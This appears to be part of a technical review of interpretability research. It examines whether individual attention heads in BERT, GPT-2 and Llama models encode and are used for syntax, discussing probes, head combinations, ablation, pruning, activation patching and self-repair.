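Selectivity was often very low. A probe with one matrix found 89.0% of the real parents and 82.4% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the real parents and 93.0% of the random ones. On an untrained network, the two probes still found 79.9% and 86.5% of the real parents. A high probe score on a model's vectors is therefore weak evidence by itself.

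Clark and colleagues' probe is much less open to this objection. The attention-only version has 288 numbers and no direct access to the identity of any word, so it has almost no room to memorise a separate rule for each word. The version with word vectors has far more numbers (57,600 if each vector has 100 entries), but it scored only 30 on the attention of an untrained network, using the same treebank and annotation scheme as Hewitt and Liang. The other 47 points come from training the rest of BERT's weights, since the untrained network kept BERT's word and position embeddings.

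That control doesn't show that BERT itself encodes which head to use for which pair of words, because the probe can learn this from the treebank when the attention is informative. The attention-only score of 61 is therefore safer evidence.

Researchers also disagree about how to run such controls. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task, and find that control tasks and a rival method lead to much the same choice of probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test had ranked it the most selective, so the paper questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description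 Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so that a probe that has to learn a lot gets a worse result. Unlike control tasks, this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's settings for selectivity.

### One relation split between heads

Limisiewicz and colleagues combined heads without training a probe, after noticing that a single head often finds only some instances of a relation. In BERT-base, head 9 in layer 3 links an adjective to its noun when the two are at most two positions apart. Head 10 in layer 7 links them when they are further apart, as with "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". For objects, head 9 in layer 7 finds nearby verbs and head 8 in layer 3 finds distant ones.

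The two short-distance heads have layer and head numbers each one lower than 4-10 and 8-10, Clark and colleagues' best heads for the same relations. They are probably the same heads, numbered from zero instead of one. If so, the best-known result in this field, that one head finds 86.8% of direct objects, applies mainly to nearby objects, and a different head specialises in more distant ones.

To combine heads, Limisiewicz and colleagues ranked them by accuracy on a relation and started with the best. They added another head, up to four, only if averaging its attention with the others' improved accuracy. They chose the heads on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences and tested them on a separate treebank, so these are not oracle scores. The table shows the direction of attention in which the combination did better. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

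| Relation | Positional baseline (%) | Best head (%) | Up to four heads (%) | Share of the best head's errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 56.5 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 42 |
| Adjectival modifier | 78.3 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 34 |
| Object | 39.2 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 29 |
| Subject | 45.8 | 62.7 | 76.0 | 36 |
| Nominal modifier | 25.4 | 41.5 | 54.7 | 23 |
| Conjunct | 31.7 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 22 |
| Adverbial clause | 9.3 | 26.3 | 40.7 | 20 |

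Determiners come closest to being localised in a single head, since one head finds 95% of them and adding the others gains two points. For subjects and nominal modifiers, adding the other heads gains about 13 points each. But these gains depend on how many cases the single head misses, and the other heads correct a larger share of the errors on determiners than on any other relation in the table.

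A gain from averaging also doesn't prove that the heads carry different parts of a relation. Averaging would also help two heads that follow the same links but make unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. The split between near and far links is better evidence, but Limisiewicz and colleagues illustrate it with example sentences and don't report each head's accuracy by distance. Those figures would be easy to produce and would nearly settle whether the heads carry different parts.

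*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* suggests one reason a relation might need several heads. Finding a word's parent is harder if attention has to point in independent or even conflicting directions. A head has only one set of query and key matrices, so it may not be able to handle a relation whose parents vary widely.

### From several heads to a whole tree

Limisiewicz and colleagues also built whole trees, with the true root of each sentence supplied and the standard annotation unchanged:

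| Heads combined | Number of heads | UAS |
|---|---|---|
| None (right-branching baseline) | 0 | 35.5 |
| One per direction, the same for all relations | 2 | 36.0 |
| One per relation and direction | 15 | 37.4 |
| Four per direction, the same for all relations | 8 | 51.2 |
| Up to four per relation and direction | 48 | 52.0 |
| The same, but chosen on only 20 sentences | 36 | 43.6 |

Using 15 specialist heads instead of two general ones adds only 1.4 points, probably because the treebank no longer supplies each word's relation. Even with 48 heads, only 21.7% of words get both the right parent and the right relation label.

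Using four general heads in each direction instead of one adds 15 points. These eight heads do nearly as well as the 48, which suggests that the tree is spread over a handful of heads rather than the whole model.

There is little reason to think the probe learned the task here, because the treebank determines only which heads go into the combination, at most 96 choices, and a few numbers for weighting the two directions. Choosing one of 144 heads takes about 7.2 bits, so all 96 choices come to less than 700 bits, far too few to memorise how thousands of words behave.

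Some of the 48 heads serve several relations. In both BERT and its multilingual version, some heads belong to the combinations for adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners at once. Limisiewicz and colleagues observe that such heads tend to find the main word of a phrase. BERT's heads therefore don't match the treebank's categories one to one, and a ranking by relation will count one general behaviour several times.

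With multilingual BERT, combined heads beat the better of the left- and right-branching baselines in seven of nine languages, but scored well below it in Turkish (29.3 against 38.8) and Korean (28.8 against 49.3).

### Different discourse trees from one model

In discourse, the evidence for complementary heads is more indirect. Huber and Carenini compared the trees that each model's ten best heads produced on GUM. Heads of the same model produced clearly different trees, especially constituency trees. They concluded that combining heads might improve on the best one, as it does for the dependency trees of sentences, but they didn't test this.

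Two heads can produce different trees and still get the same links right, if they differ only in their mistakes. The overlap between the trees can sometimes rule this out. Suppose the heads score *a* and *b*, and their trees share a proportion *o* of their links. Both heads can be right only on links they share, so the proportion of correct links that at least one of them finds is

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ a+b-o$$

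If two heads each score 45% and share 30% of their links, together they cover at least 60% of the annotated tree. If they share 50%, the same calculation guarantees only 40%, which is less than either head finds alone. Huber and Carenini measured the overlap between heads but didn't count the correct links the heads cover together, which would be more informative than this bound.

### Grammar tests with one head and with many

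*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers turned each head's attention table into a list of numbers and trained a simple classifier to identify the grammatical sentences. Most single heads scored below 0.8 on F1, where 1 is perfect. A classifier given the tables of all the heads in a layer (20, by the paper's count) scored above 0.9. The paper concludes that each head may capture only certain aspects of syntax and that a full representation requires all the heads.

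This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the experiment supports. In a sentence of eight tokens, a classifier using one head has 36 attention weights as inputs, while one combining 20 heads has 720, and each test has only about 1,800 training sentences. He and colleagues don't report the same comparison for an untrained GPT-2, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from having more inputs.

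Some of their results also fit poorly with a division of labour. Two heads, numbers 8 and 16, rank near the top for nearly all of the 12 grammatical phenomena. If heads divided grammar neatly, different heads should lead on different phenomena. Many of the lower-ranked heads do differ from one phenomenon to another.

Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, dealt with the problem of unequal inputs. They used each head's output vector, which, unlike attention scores, depends on the value vectors. They took this vector from the special first token in BERT and from the last token in GPT models. They trained a classifier on each head for ten tasks, then joined the outputs of the 12 best heads in BERT-base. The result has 768 numbers, the same size as the vector that one layer of BERT passes to the next.

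| Task (BERT-base, accuracy in %) | Last layer | Best layer | 12 best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the syntax tree | 29.8 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 69.8 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Order of two clauses swapped | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

The 12 heads beat the best layer on every task, with the same number of inputs. Jo and Myaeng chose the heads on validation data, so the selection didn't inflate the test scores. Because the heads could come from any layer, the result suggests that useful information is spread over several layers. The paper shows single heads only as colours on heat maps, so readers can't tell how far the 12 heads outperform the single best one.

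Those heat maps differ by task and by model. Information about the subject's number is concentrated in a few strong heads in BERT models but widespread in GPT and GPT-2, where many heads do well. Jo and Myaeng also found that heads that did well on syntactic tasks tended to do well on semantic ones. This result, like the two leading heads in GPT-2 XL, suggests that some heads are more informative in general.

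### What one head could hold

The design of an attention head doesn't force a model to spread the structure across heads. Pimentel and colleagues trained a single-head probe that recovered 90% of the tree information from BERT, 89% from ALBERT and 82% from RoBERTa, the latter two being related models.

Their probe is more open than Clark and colleagues' to the objection that it learned the task, because its query and key matrices contain about 98,000 numbers, all trained on trees. The probe did much worse on an untrained network, which partly answers the objection. But the 90% estimates what a head could extract from BERT's vectors. It is only an upper limit on what BERT's heads do extract, which Pimentel and colleagues consider the more interesting question.

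They cite Clark and colleagues' combined probe as partial support for BERT's use of syntax being distributed across its heads. Another possibility is that predicting hidden words doesn't require a full parse anywhere in the model, and that the heads together hold less of the parse than could be recovered from the vectors. The 61 UAS from all the heads shows that they capture much of the tree, but it is consistent with both explanations.

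### How quickly the score rises

The most direct way to compare one head with many is to add heads one at a time and plot the score. Let $f(k)$ be the score of the best combination that uses the first *k* heads, chosen on one set of sentences and tested on another. The figures below are invented to show three patterns:

| Pattern | 1 head | 2 heads | 4 heads | All heads | All except the best head |
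|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 25 |
| Redundant | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| Complementary | 25 | 38 | 52 | 61 | 55 |

A curve that is flat from the start means one head is enough, though other heads may carry the same information. Leaving out the best head and rerunning the analysis would show whether they do. A slow rise suggests complementary heads, provided the added heads find new links and don't just average out noise. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the rise comes from extra inputs alone.

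The order in which researchers add heads also matters. If they add them by individual score alone, several near-copies of the best head may come first, and the curve will look flat until they reach a useful head. Limisiewicz and colleagues' rule avoids this by skipping any head that doesn't improve the average.

For single relations, two heads were significantly more accurate than one. Adding more heads made no difference for most relations and helped slightly for a few, such as objects.

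For whole trees, their results give a rough curve of performance against number of heads, although the smaller sets of heads aren't necessarily part of the larger ones. The 48 heads beat the right-branching baseline by 16.5 points. Two heads achieve 3% of that gain, the 15 specialists 12%, and the eight general heads 95%. Clark and colleagues' probe gives only the two ends of such a curve, one head and all 144.

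The curve may look different in larger and newer models. In the translation experiments of *Separating Syntax from Language*, one head dominates its layer in Llama 3 and in Aya Expanse. In mGPT, the two strongest heads have only 1.44 and 1.27 times the layer's average effect on syntax, so the effect is spread across several heads. The strongest head also influences which language mGPT writes in, so its contribution to syntax is hard to isolate.

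## Whether the model relies on its best-scoring head

The fourth premise is that the model uses the information its best-scoring head carries. To test this, researchers change a head and see how the model's output changes. Their results suggest that models benefit from heads that track syntax, but that most single heads are dispensable as long as the others remain. The most direct test would be to disable the head that scores best on a relation and then check predictions that depend on that relation, but none of the studies below does this.

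### What attention weights leave open

Head scoring does not use the value vectors, so a head that links every object to its verb could be passing on the verb's meaning, its tense or almost nothing, and later layers might not use any of it.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge a related finding by Jain and Wallace, who showed that one can often change attention weights substantially without altering a model's predictions.

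A head can also matter without a recognisable attention pattern. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) used causal tests to select the heads GPT-2 needs for subject-verb agreement, then examined their attention. Some of these heads attend strongly from the verb to its subject. Others spread their attention over all the earlier words, or attend mainly to the current position whatever the subject is. A search for the best match with a treebank would probably miss heads like these. The paper describes its sorting of heads as insightful but not conclusive.

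### Ablation, pruning and patching

Ablation removes a head's contribution. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, give each head in a layer a switch $\xi_h$:

$$\text{attention output}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\xi_h\,\text{head}_h$$

Each head has a switch that normally equals 1. Setting it to 0 deletes the head, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the model relies on it. Researchers can also replace the head's output with its average over many texts (mean ablation) or with its output on a different text (resample ablation). Mean ablation keeps the head's average contribution and removes only what varies between inputs.

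Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, disable a head by making it attend equally to every token. The head still passes on information, but no longer selects which tokens that information comes from. This method is the closest match to head scoring, which is also based only on which tokens the head selects.

Pruning removes many heads together. Researchers either rank the heads and delete them from the bottom, or train the model to manage with fewer.

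Activation patching replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another. Suppose researchers run a model on "The dog" and compare the probabilities it gives to "barks" and "bark" as the next word. They also run it on "The dogs", save one head's output, and insert that output into the run on "The dog". If "bark" then becomes more likely relative to "barks", the head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model uses it. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applies this test to each head in turn and compares the resulting maps of important heads between languages.

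Patching gives more specific evidence than ablation. If the model needs a head for general processing, ablating that head would make it look important even if it had nothing to do with grammar. Patching the head's output between two prompts that differ only in grammatical number would have little effect, because the output would be nearly the same for both.

### Specialised heads in translation models

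Voita and colleagues' *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* is the best-known evidence that models use syntactic heads. It studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 encoder heads. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it beat the positional baseline by at least 10% on one of four relations. In the English-Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head linked 84% of objects to their verbs, compared with 46% for the baseline. For adjectival modifiers, the best head scored 81% and the baseline 80%.

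They also estimated how much each head contributed to the model's most likely next word. A few heads in each layer contributed more than the others. In the first layer, the top head attends to the rarest words in the sentence, a role that a treebank could not reveal.

To prune the encoder, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training the finished model with a penalty on open gates:

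$$L = L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{h=1}^{48}P(g_h\neq 0)$$

Here $g_h$ is the gate of head *h*, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. They trained the encoder and its gates but froze the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for the deleted heads.

The model trained on the more difficult of two text collections lost only 0.15 BLEU with 10 of its 48 heads left. (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and the full model scored about 30.) The model trained on the easier collection, which consisted of subtitles, lost 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. Pruning removed specialised heads last, and when the subtitle model still had 17 heads, they included at least one for every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

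This is good evidence that translation benefits from attention to syntactic relations, but weaker evidence about any particular head, because the encoder kept learning as heads were removed. Some of the remaining positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well, so a function could move to a different head. In the full model, several heads also tracked the same relation. The best-scoring head for a relation may therefore have been among those removed.

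The result isn't specific to grammar either, since heads that attend to the next or previous word also survived.

### Removing heads one at a time

Michel and colleagues deleted each of the 96 encoder heads in an English-French translation model in turn, without further training. Only eight deletions changed the BLEU score significantly at the 1% level, and four of those improved it. The largest loss was 0.53, from a starting score of 36.05. About one of the eight could be a false positive, since 96 tests at the 1% level produce about one false positive on average. They also tested BERT-base after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and deleting most of its 144 heads individually made little difference.

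Although the model can do without most heads individually, it still needs most of them together. Michel and colleagues also ranked all the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each head's on/off switch, then removed them cumulatively from the bottom of the ranking. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that.

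The 20% figure is much lower than the 79% of encoder heads that Voita and colleagues removed, partly because Michel and colleagues pruned every kind of attention in the model, including the attention from the decoder to the English sentence, which is the most sensitive to pruning. When they pruned only the encoder's heads and kept 20% of them, BLEU fell by about 6 points to around 30, compared with a loss of 0.15 when Voita and colleagues kept 21% and retrained. The models and languages differ, but retraining probably explains much of the gap, because it lets the remaining heads learn new functions.

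Michel and colleagues didn't classify heads by linguistic function, so their results can't show whether BERT's best head for direct objects is dispensable. Kovaleva and colleagues came closer to testing this. They took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that links words such as "agitated" to the participants in the situation they describe. For each of BERT-base's 144 heads, they found the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence, then averaged these weights across sentences. Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209.

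Kovaleva and colleagues then disabled heads in copies of BERT that they had trained on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Disabling either of the two FrameNet heads did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. They concluded that the trained models don't rely on this semantic information.

That conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that BERT never uses the heads. The researchers disabled the two heads separately, so each could have made up for the loss of the other. The tasks may also not require the information. In the models for sentence similarity and entailment, two other heads mattered most, and both attended to words that appear in both sentences. If comparing the sentences word by word is enough to do well, a head that tracks who is agitated would add little.

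Disabling some heads even raised accuracy, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. That figure is the best of 144 attempts, so luck probably inflates it. But on two of the tasks, disabling a random head improved accuracy on average, which that kind of luck can't explain.

### Why an important head can look dispensable

Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either one would have no effect, but deleting both would reduce the model's accuracy to chance. An experiment that removes one head at a time would therefore give both an importance of zero, even though the model depends on the information they carry. Such redundancy would produce the pattern that Michel and colleagues found, in which single deletions are harmless but cumulative deletions reduce performance.

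Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT often have similar attention patterns. They suggest that dropout may be the cause. During training, dropout sets some attention weights to zero at random, which discourages the model from depending on any one of them.

Compensation is a different problem, because the other components change their behaviour only after the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer made up for some of the loss. An ablation typically affected only a few of the layers after it. The models compensated even though they were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

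Researchers can measure compensation because a transformer's output is a sum. The score it gives a candidate word before the softmax, called a logit, adds up contributions from every head and every MLP block. An MLP block is a small network that follows the heads in each layer and processes each token separately. A head's direct effect is its own contribution to the logit of the right word. If the rest of the model doesn't react, ablating the head should change the logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Any difference is self-repair:

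$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, a head might add 2.0 to the logit of the right word. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5, and the ablation would measure only a quarter of the head's usual contribution.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this measurement for the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and left a small but noticeable difference in the logit. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no heads or MLP blocks after them. There, the adjustment presumably comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the summed vector.

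*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces how self-repair works in one task. The prompt is something like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Heads known as name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. When the researchers ablated the name movers in layer 9, later backup heads attended to the name more and raised its logit. Later negative heads, which normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have favoured, attended to it less and so lowered its logit less. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

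Negative heads may also help explain why deleting a head sometimes improves performance. The model uses these heads, but they make the right answer less likely.

A harmless ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a head. Ablating several similar heads together would reveal redundancy, and reporting the direct effect alongside the total change would reveal compensation. But Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that backup heads can make the model look more redundant than it is in normal operation, because they become active only after the ablation.

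### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Ablation can also make a head look more important than it is. Deleting a head can produce internal values that never occurred in training, and Kadem and Zheng warn that the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the head's function. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues describe how a pattern might develop early in training and later lose its function, while other parts of the model learn to cancel its output. Deleting the head would then leave the cancelling signal in place and cause errors, even though the model would work well with both removed.

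Tests on a finished model also can't show whether it needed a head during training. Voita and colleagues' results suggest that heads which can be removed later still help at that stage. After they pruned a translation model from 144 attention heads to 26, it scored 28.90 BLEU. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They trained BERT-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia, and added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

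$$L=L_{\text{hidden words}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma_{ij}$$

*D*(*i*) is the set of dependents of word *i*, according to an automatic parser, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words *i* and *j*. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between syntactically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it.

In ordinary training, the UAS from the best heads jumps, and accuracy on BLiMP, a test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, starts to climb soon afterwards. When the penalty is applied throughout training, neither increase clearly appears. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps. Higher is better in every column except the error on hidden words.

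| Attention between related words | Error on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop. The drop in BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67 supports a causal role, but "necessary" is too strong for the benchmark as a whole. Random guessing would score 0.50, so the penalised model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

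The penalty also raised the error on hidden words and lowered GLUE scores, so it harmed more than the model's grammar. Because related words are often next to each other, some of the harm may come from making it harder for the model to use nearby words at all.

In the rewarded model, Chen and colleagues pushed attention towards the automatic parser's links. The model did no better on BLiMP than the ordinary model and much worse on everything else. Evidently, raising a model's head scores doesn't necessarily improve its grammar.

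A brief penalty at the start slightly reduced the error on hidden words, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns better if it can't rely on syntax immediately. When the penalty lasted too long, the jump in UAS did not occur.

This experiment deals with the vestigial-pattern problem better than any ablation, because the penalised model never had the pattern. But the penalty applied to syntactic attention wherever it appeared, so the experiment can't show that BERT depends on one particular head.

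### Large language models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to disagree about whether single heads matter for syntax in larger models. They measured different things.

*Separating Syntax from Language*, from September 2026, patched activations between translation prompts. One prompt asks for "the green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and another asks for "the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. If a patch from the Dutch prompt makes the model continue in French with "verte" (green) instead of "voiture" (car), the patch has transferred the word order but not the language. In Llama 3 8B, patching layer 14 had this effect, while patching layer 17 also changed the language.

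The researchers then patched individual heads within one layer of each model, which produced the ratios mentioned earlier. One head in Llama 3 and one in Aya Expanse were far above their layer's average, while mGPT's heads were more even.

These ratios don't show how large the effects are. A head that raises a word's probability to 3% has a ratio of 3 if the average in its layer is 1%. On the noun-phrase prompts used for the head search, even patching a whole layer raised the probability of a word with only the word order changed by at most 0.09 in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT. The effect in mGPT is so small that it is hard to say much about how each of its heads contributes.

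The choice of layer is another weakness. The researchers searched for heads in layer 15 of Aya Expanse and layer 11 of mGPT. On the same prompts, the largest effect of this kind came from layer 11 in Aya Expanse and layer 7 in mGPT, so stronger heads could be in other layers.

A second test suggests that the selected heads play a real but limited role. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in another target language. Predictions shifted more when the two languages had different word orders than when they had the same one, but the language of the predictions hardly changed. The researchers describe the effect as small and attribute this to replacing only one head. The effect was weaker in Aya Expanse.

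Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) also used Llama 3 8B in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*. They fine-tuned it to transform sentences, such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". The model produced exactly the right sentence 96.4% of the time on single transformations. They then zeroed every head and MLP block, one at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the key word in the transformation fell. Several heads contributed to each transformation and none was a bottleneck. MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

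The 65% doesn't mean that attention matters less than the MLP blocks. The model has 32 MLP blocks and 1,024 heads, so deleting an MLP block removes much more of the network than deleting a head. Deleting heads one at a time will also understate attention's total contribution if the remaining heads compensate for the deleted one. The researchers report that 38% of the contribution comes from layers 24 to 32, which make up about a quarter of the network, so the effect is only mildly concentrated there.

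In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched Gemma-9B for small sets of heads that are enough for a task. Their grammar task was to distinguish correct sentences, such as "Leslie isn't firing that actress", from incorrect ones, such as "Leslie isn't firing that actresses". They removed the quarter of the layers that mattered most, then looked for a set of heads in those layers from which restoring any ten would recover enough of the lost performance. Over 20 repetitions, a few heads, which they call "super-heads", appeared in almost every set for grammar. Other heads varied between repetitions, which they take as a sign that several equivalent sets may exist.

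Two features of the method limit what the recurring heads show. First, it measures the accuracy of a simple classifier on the model's final vectors, not the model's own answers, so it shows that the heads help to encode the distinction but not that the model uses it. Second, the standard for recovery was low. Accuracy was 0.86 with all the heads and 0.50, the same as guessing, without the critical layers. A set of heads had to recover only a quarter of that difference, for an accuracy of about 0.59.

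The definition also makes a bottleneck impossible in any set of more than ten heads, because if any ten are enough, the model can lose any one and use the others.

| | Word order in translation | Sentence transformations | Determiner-noun agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3, Aya Expanse, mGPT | Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Gemma-9B |
| Intervention | Patch one head | Zero one head or MLP block | Remove layers, restore sets of heads |
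| Heads considered | One layer per model | All | The most critical quarter of layers |
| Measure | Effect relative to the layer's average | Fall in probability of the key word | Accuracy of a classifier on the final vectors |
| Finding | One head stands out in two of three models | No single bottleneck | A few heads recur |

These findings are compatible. A head can have several times the average effect in its layer without the whole model depending on it, and it can appear in most sets even if other heads could replace it. The findings could conflict only if they used the same task, the same measure and a search over the same heads.

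Work on subject-verb agreement suggests that one head could be the main route for a piece of information while other components, including MLP blocks, do most of the remaining processing. In Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies head 7 in layer 13 as the one that carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Individual units inside the MLP blocks then promote or suppress particular verb forms. Attention contributes very little at the subject itself. When the researchers replaced the subject's attention to itself with an average, the model's preference for the right verb form fell by only 1.5%.

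All of these studies selected heads by their effect on the model, and none ranked heads against a treebank. They are evidence that some heads matter for syntax, but they don't show whether those heads would also score highest against a treebank. Checking this would take little work, because the attention weights are already available.

### How far the choice of test matters

Kadem and Zheng list several other reasons for caution about interventions on heads. Different measures of performance can rank the same heads differently, and a head that is essential on one dataset may be redundant on another. One head may also have several functions, so an ablation can show that it matters without showing why. Most ablations test whether a model needs a component, and few test whether the component is enough. (Their summaries of individual papers need checking. For instance, they say that Voita and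 colleagues found positional heads to be among the least important, when those heads were among the most important.)

Differences between datasets seem to be a manageable problem, at least within one task. Michel and colleagues repeated their deletions for both the translation model and BERT on a second test set with a different kind of text. The effects of deleting each head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter on the other.

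The choice of task is a more serious limitation. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and a head could help with that while contributing nothing to a classifier later built on top of BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues measured only the seven later tasks, so their results don't rule this out.

Clark and colleagues count a learned pattern as a finding even if a later task doesn't always use it. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses head scores because attention often fails to explain predictions. But it only supports a claim about what training produces, not the common inference that a model with a head that finds objects uses that head to handle objects.

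Head 8-10 in BERT, which finds 86.8% of direct objects, would be a good place to test that step. Researchers could hide verbs that have an object, make the head's attention uniform, and see whether BERT gets worse at predicting them. For comparison, they could disable other heads in layer 8 or hide verbs without objects. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a separate head that specialises in distant objects, so the experiment should also disable the two heads together, in case each compensates for the loss of the other.

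## Information that no single head holds

Disabling head 8-10 would test whether BERT relies on that head. But this test, like the third premise, that the information is in the best head, depends on the assumption that the head is the natural unit of grammatical knowledge. The premise can fail because the information exists only in a combination of heads, or because one head does several unrelated jobs and its score measures only one of them.

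### Two heads that score at chance

Suppose a verb could have either of two nouns as its subject, and that two heads each attend from the verb to one of the nouns. Four kinds of sentence are equally common:

| Head A attends to | Head B attends to | Correct subject |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | First noun | First noun |
| First noun | Second noun | Second noun |
| Second noun | First noun | Second noun |
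| Second noun | Second noun | First noun |

Each head is right in two of the four rows, which is chance, so the minimum, median, mean and maximum over the two heads are all 50%. Reversing a head's choice also scores 50%. But the two heads together always determine the subject, which is the first noun when they agree and the second when they differ. In the earlier decomposition, the redundant and unique terms are zero and the synergy is one bit.

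A weighted sum of the two heads' attention also scores 50%, whatever the weights. Both heads switch nouns between the first and last rows, and between the two middle rows. Each switch reverses the sum's choice but leaves the correct subject the same, so the sum is right in only one row of each pair. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the rule, and so could an MLP block inside the model. None of the studies described so far found a dependency relation encoded this way, but head scores and weighted sums could not have revealed one.

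### Name position in GPT-2

The nearest real case comes from a dispute about method. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that learned interventions on a model can produce "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). As part of their reply, they searched the heads of GPT-2 small for one piece of information.

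Their prompts are like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which John gives someone a drink and the right next word is "Mary". A model can solve this by working out whether the repeated name, "John", came first or second, then choosing the other name. To find where GPT-2 represents this "name position", Wu and colleagues ran it on a base prompt and on a source prompt with the opposite name position. They then changed the base run along one direction only:

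$$u_{\text{new}}=u_{\text{base}}+\big[(u_{\text{source}}-u_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Here *u* is the vector at some point in the model, such as a head's output, and *v* is a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues trained *v* on 200 pairs of prompts and tested it on a sentence template not used in training. If *v* carries name position, the swap should change the model's answer from "Mary" to "John". Interchange accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the answer expected after the swap.

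The information mostly appears in layer 8, counting from zero:

| Where the direction lies | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Input to the layer | about 11 |
| Any single head | 0 |
| Heads 6 and 10 together | under 20 |
| The layer's whole attention output | about 48 |
| Output of the layer | about 69 |

Wu and colleagues also ran a leave-one-head-out test. They fitted a direction to 11 of the 12 heads, leaving out each head in turn, and recorded how far the accuracy fell. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered accuracy the most, which agrees with earlier work that had named those two heads as the source of the information. Since the two heads alone reach less than 20%, Wu and colleagues conclude that the full information requires all the heads. The information is less distributed in layer 7, where leaving out any of three heads made almost no difference.

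A head that scores 0% may still hold the information. Interchange accuracy counts only swaps that change the model's answer, and when researchers swap one head, the other 11 still carry the base prompt's value. Suppose four heads each held a complete copy of the name position and the model added up their contributions. A swapped head would be outweighed three to one, so every head would score 0% even though any of the four could supply the answer. The leave-one-out result doesn't rule this out, because the omitted head might have had a larger effect than the rest.

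The experiment therefore shows that no single head in the layer controls the model's answer through name position. The heads may encode the position jointly, or several may each encode it separately, and Wu and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Training a probe on each head's output would help to distinguish them, since probes would succeed on heads that each encode the position and fail on heads that encode it only jointly.

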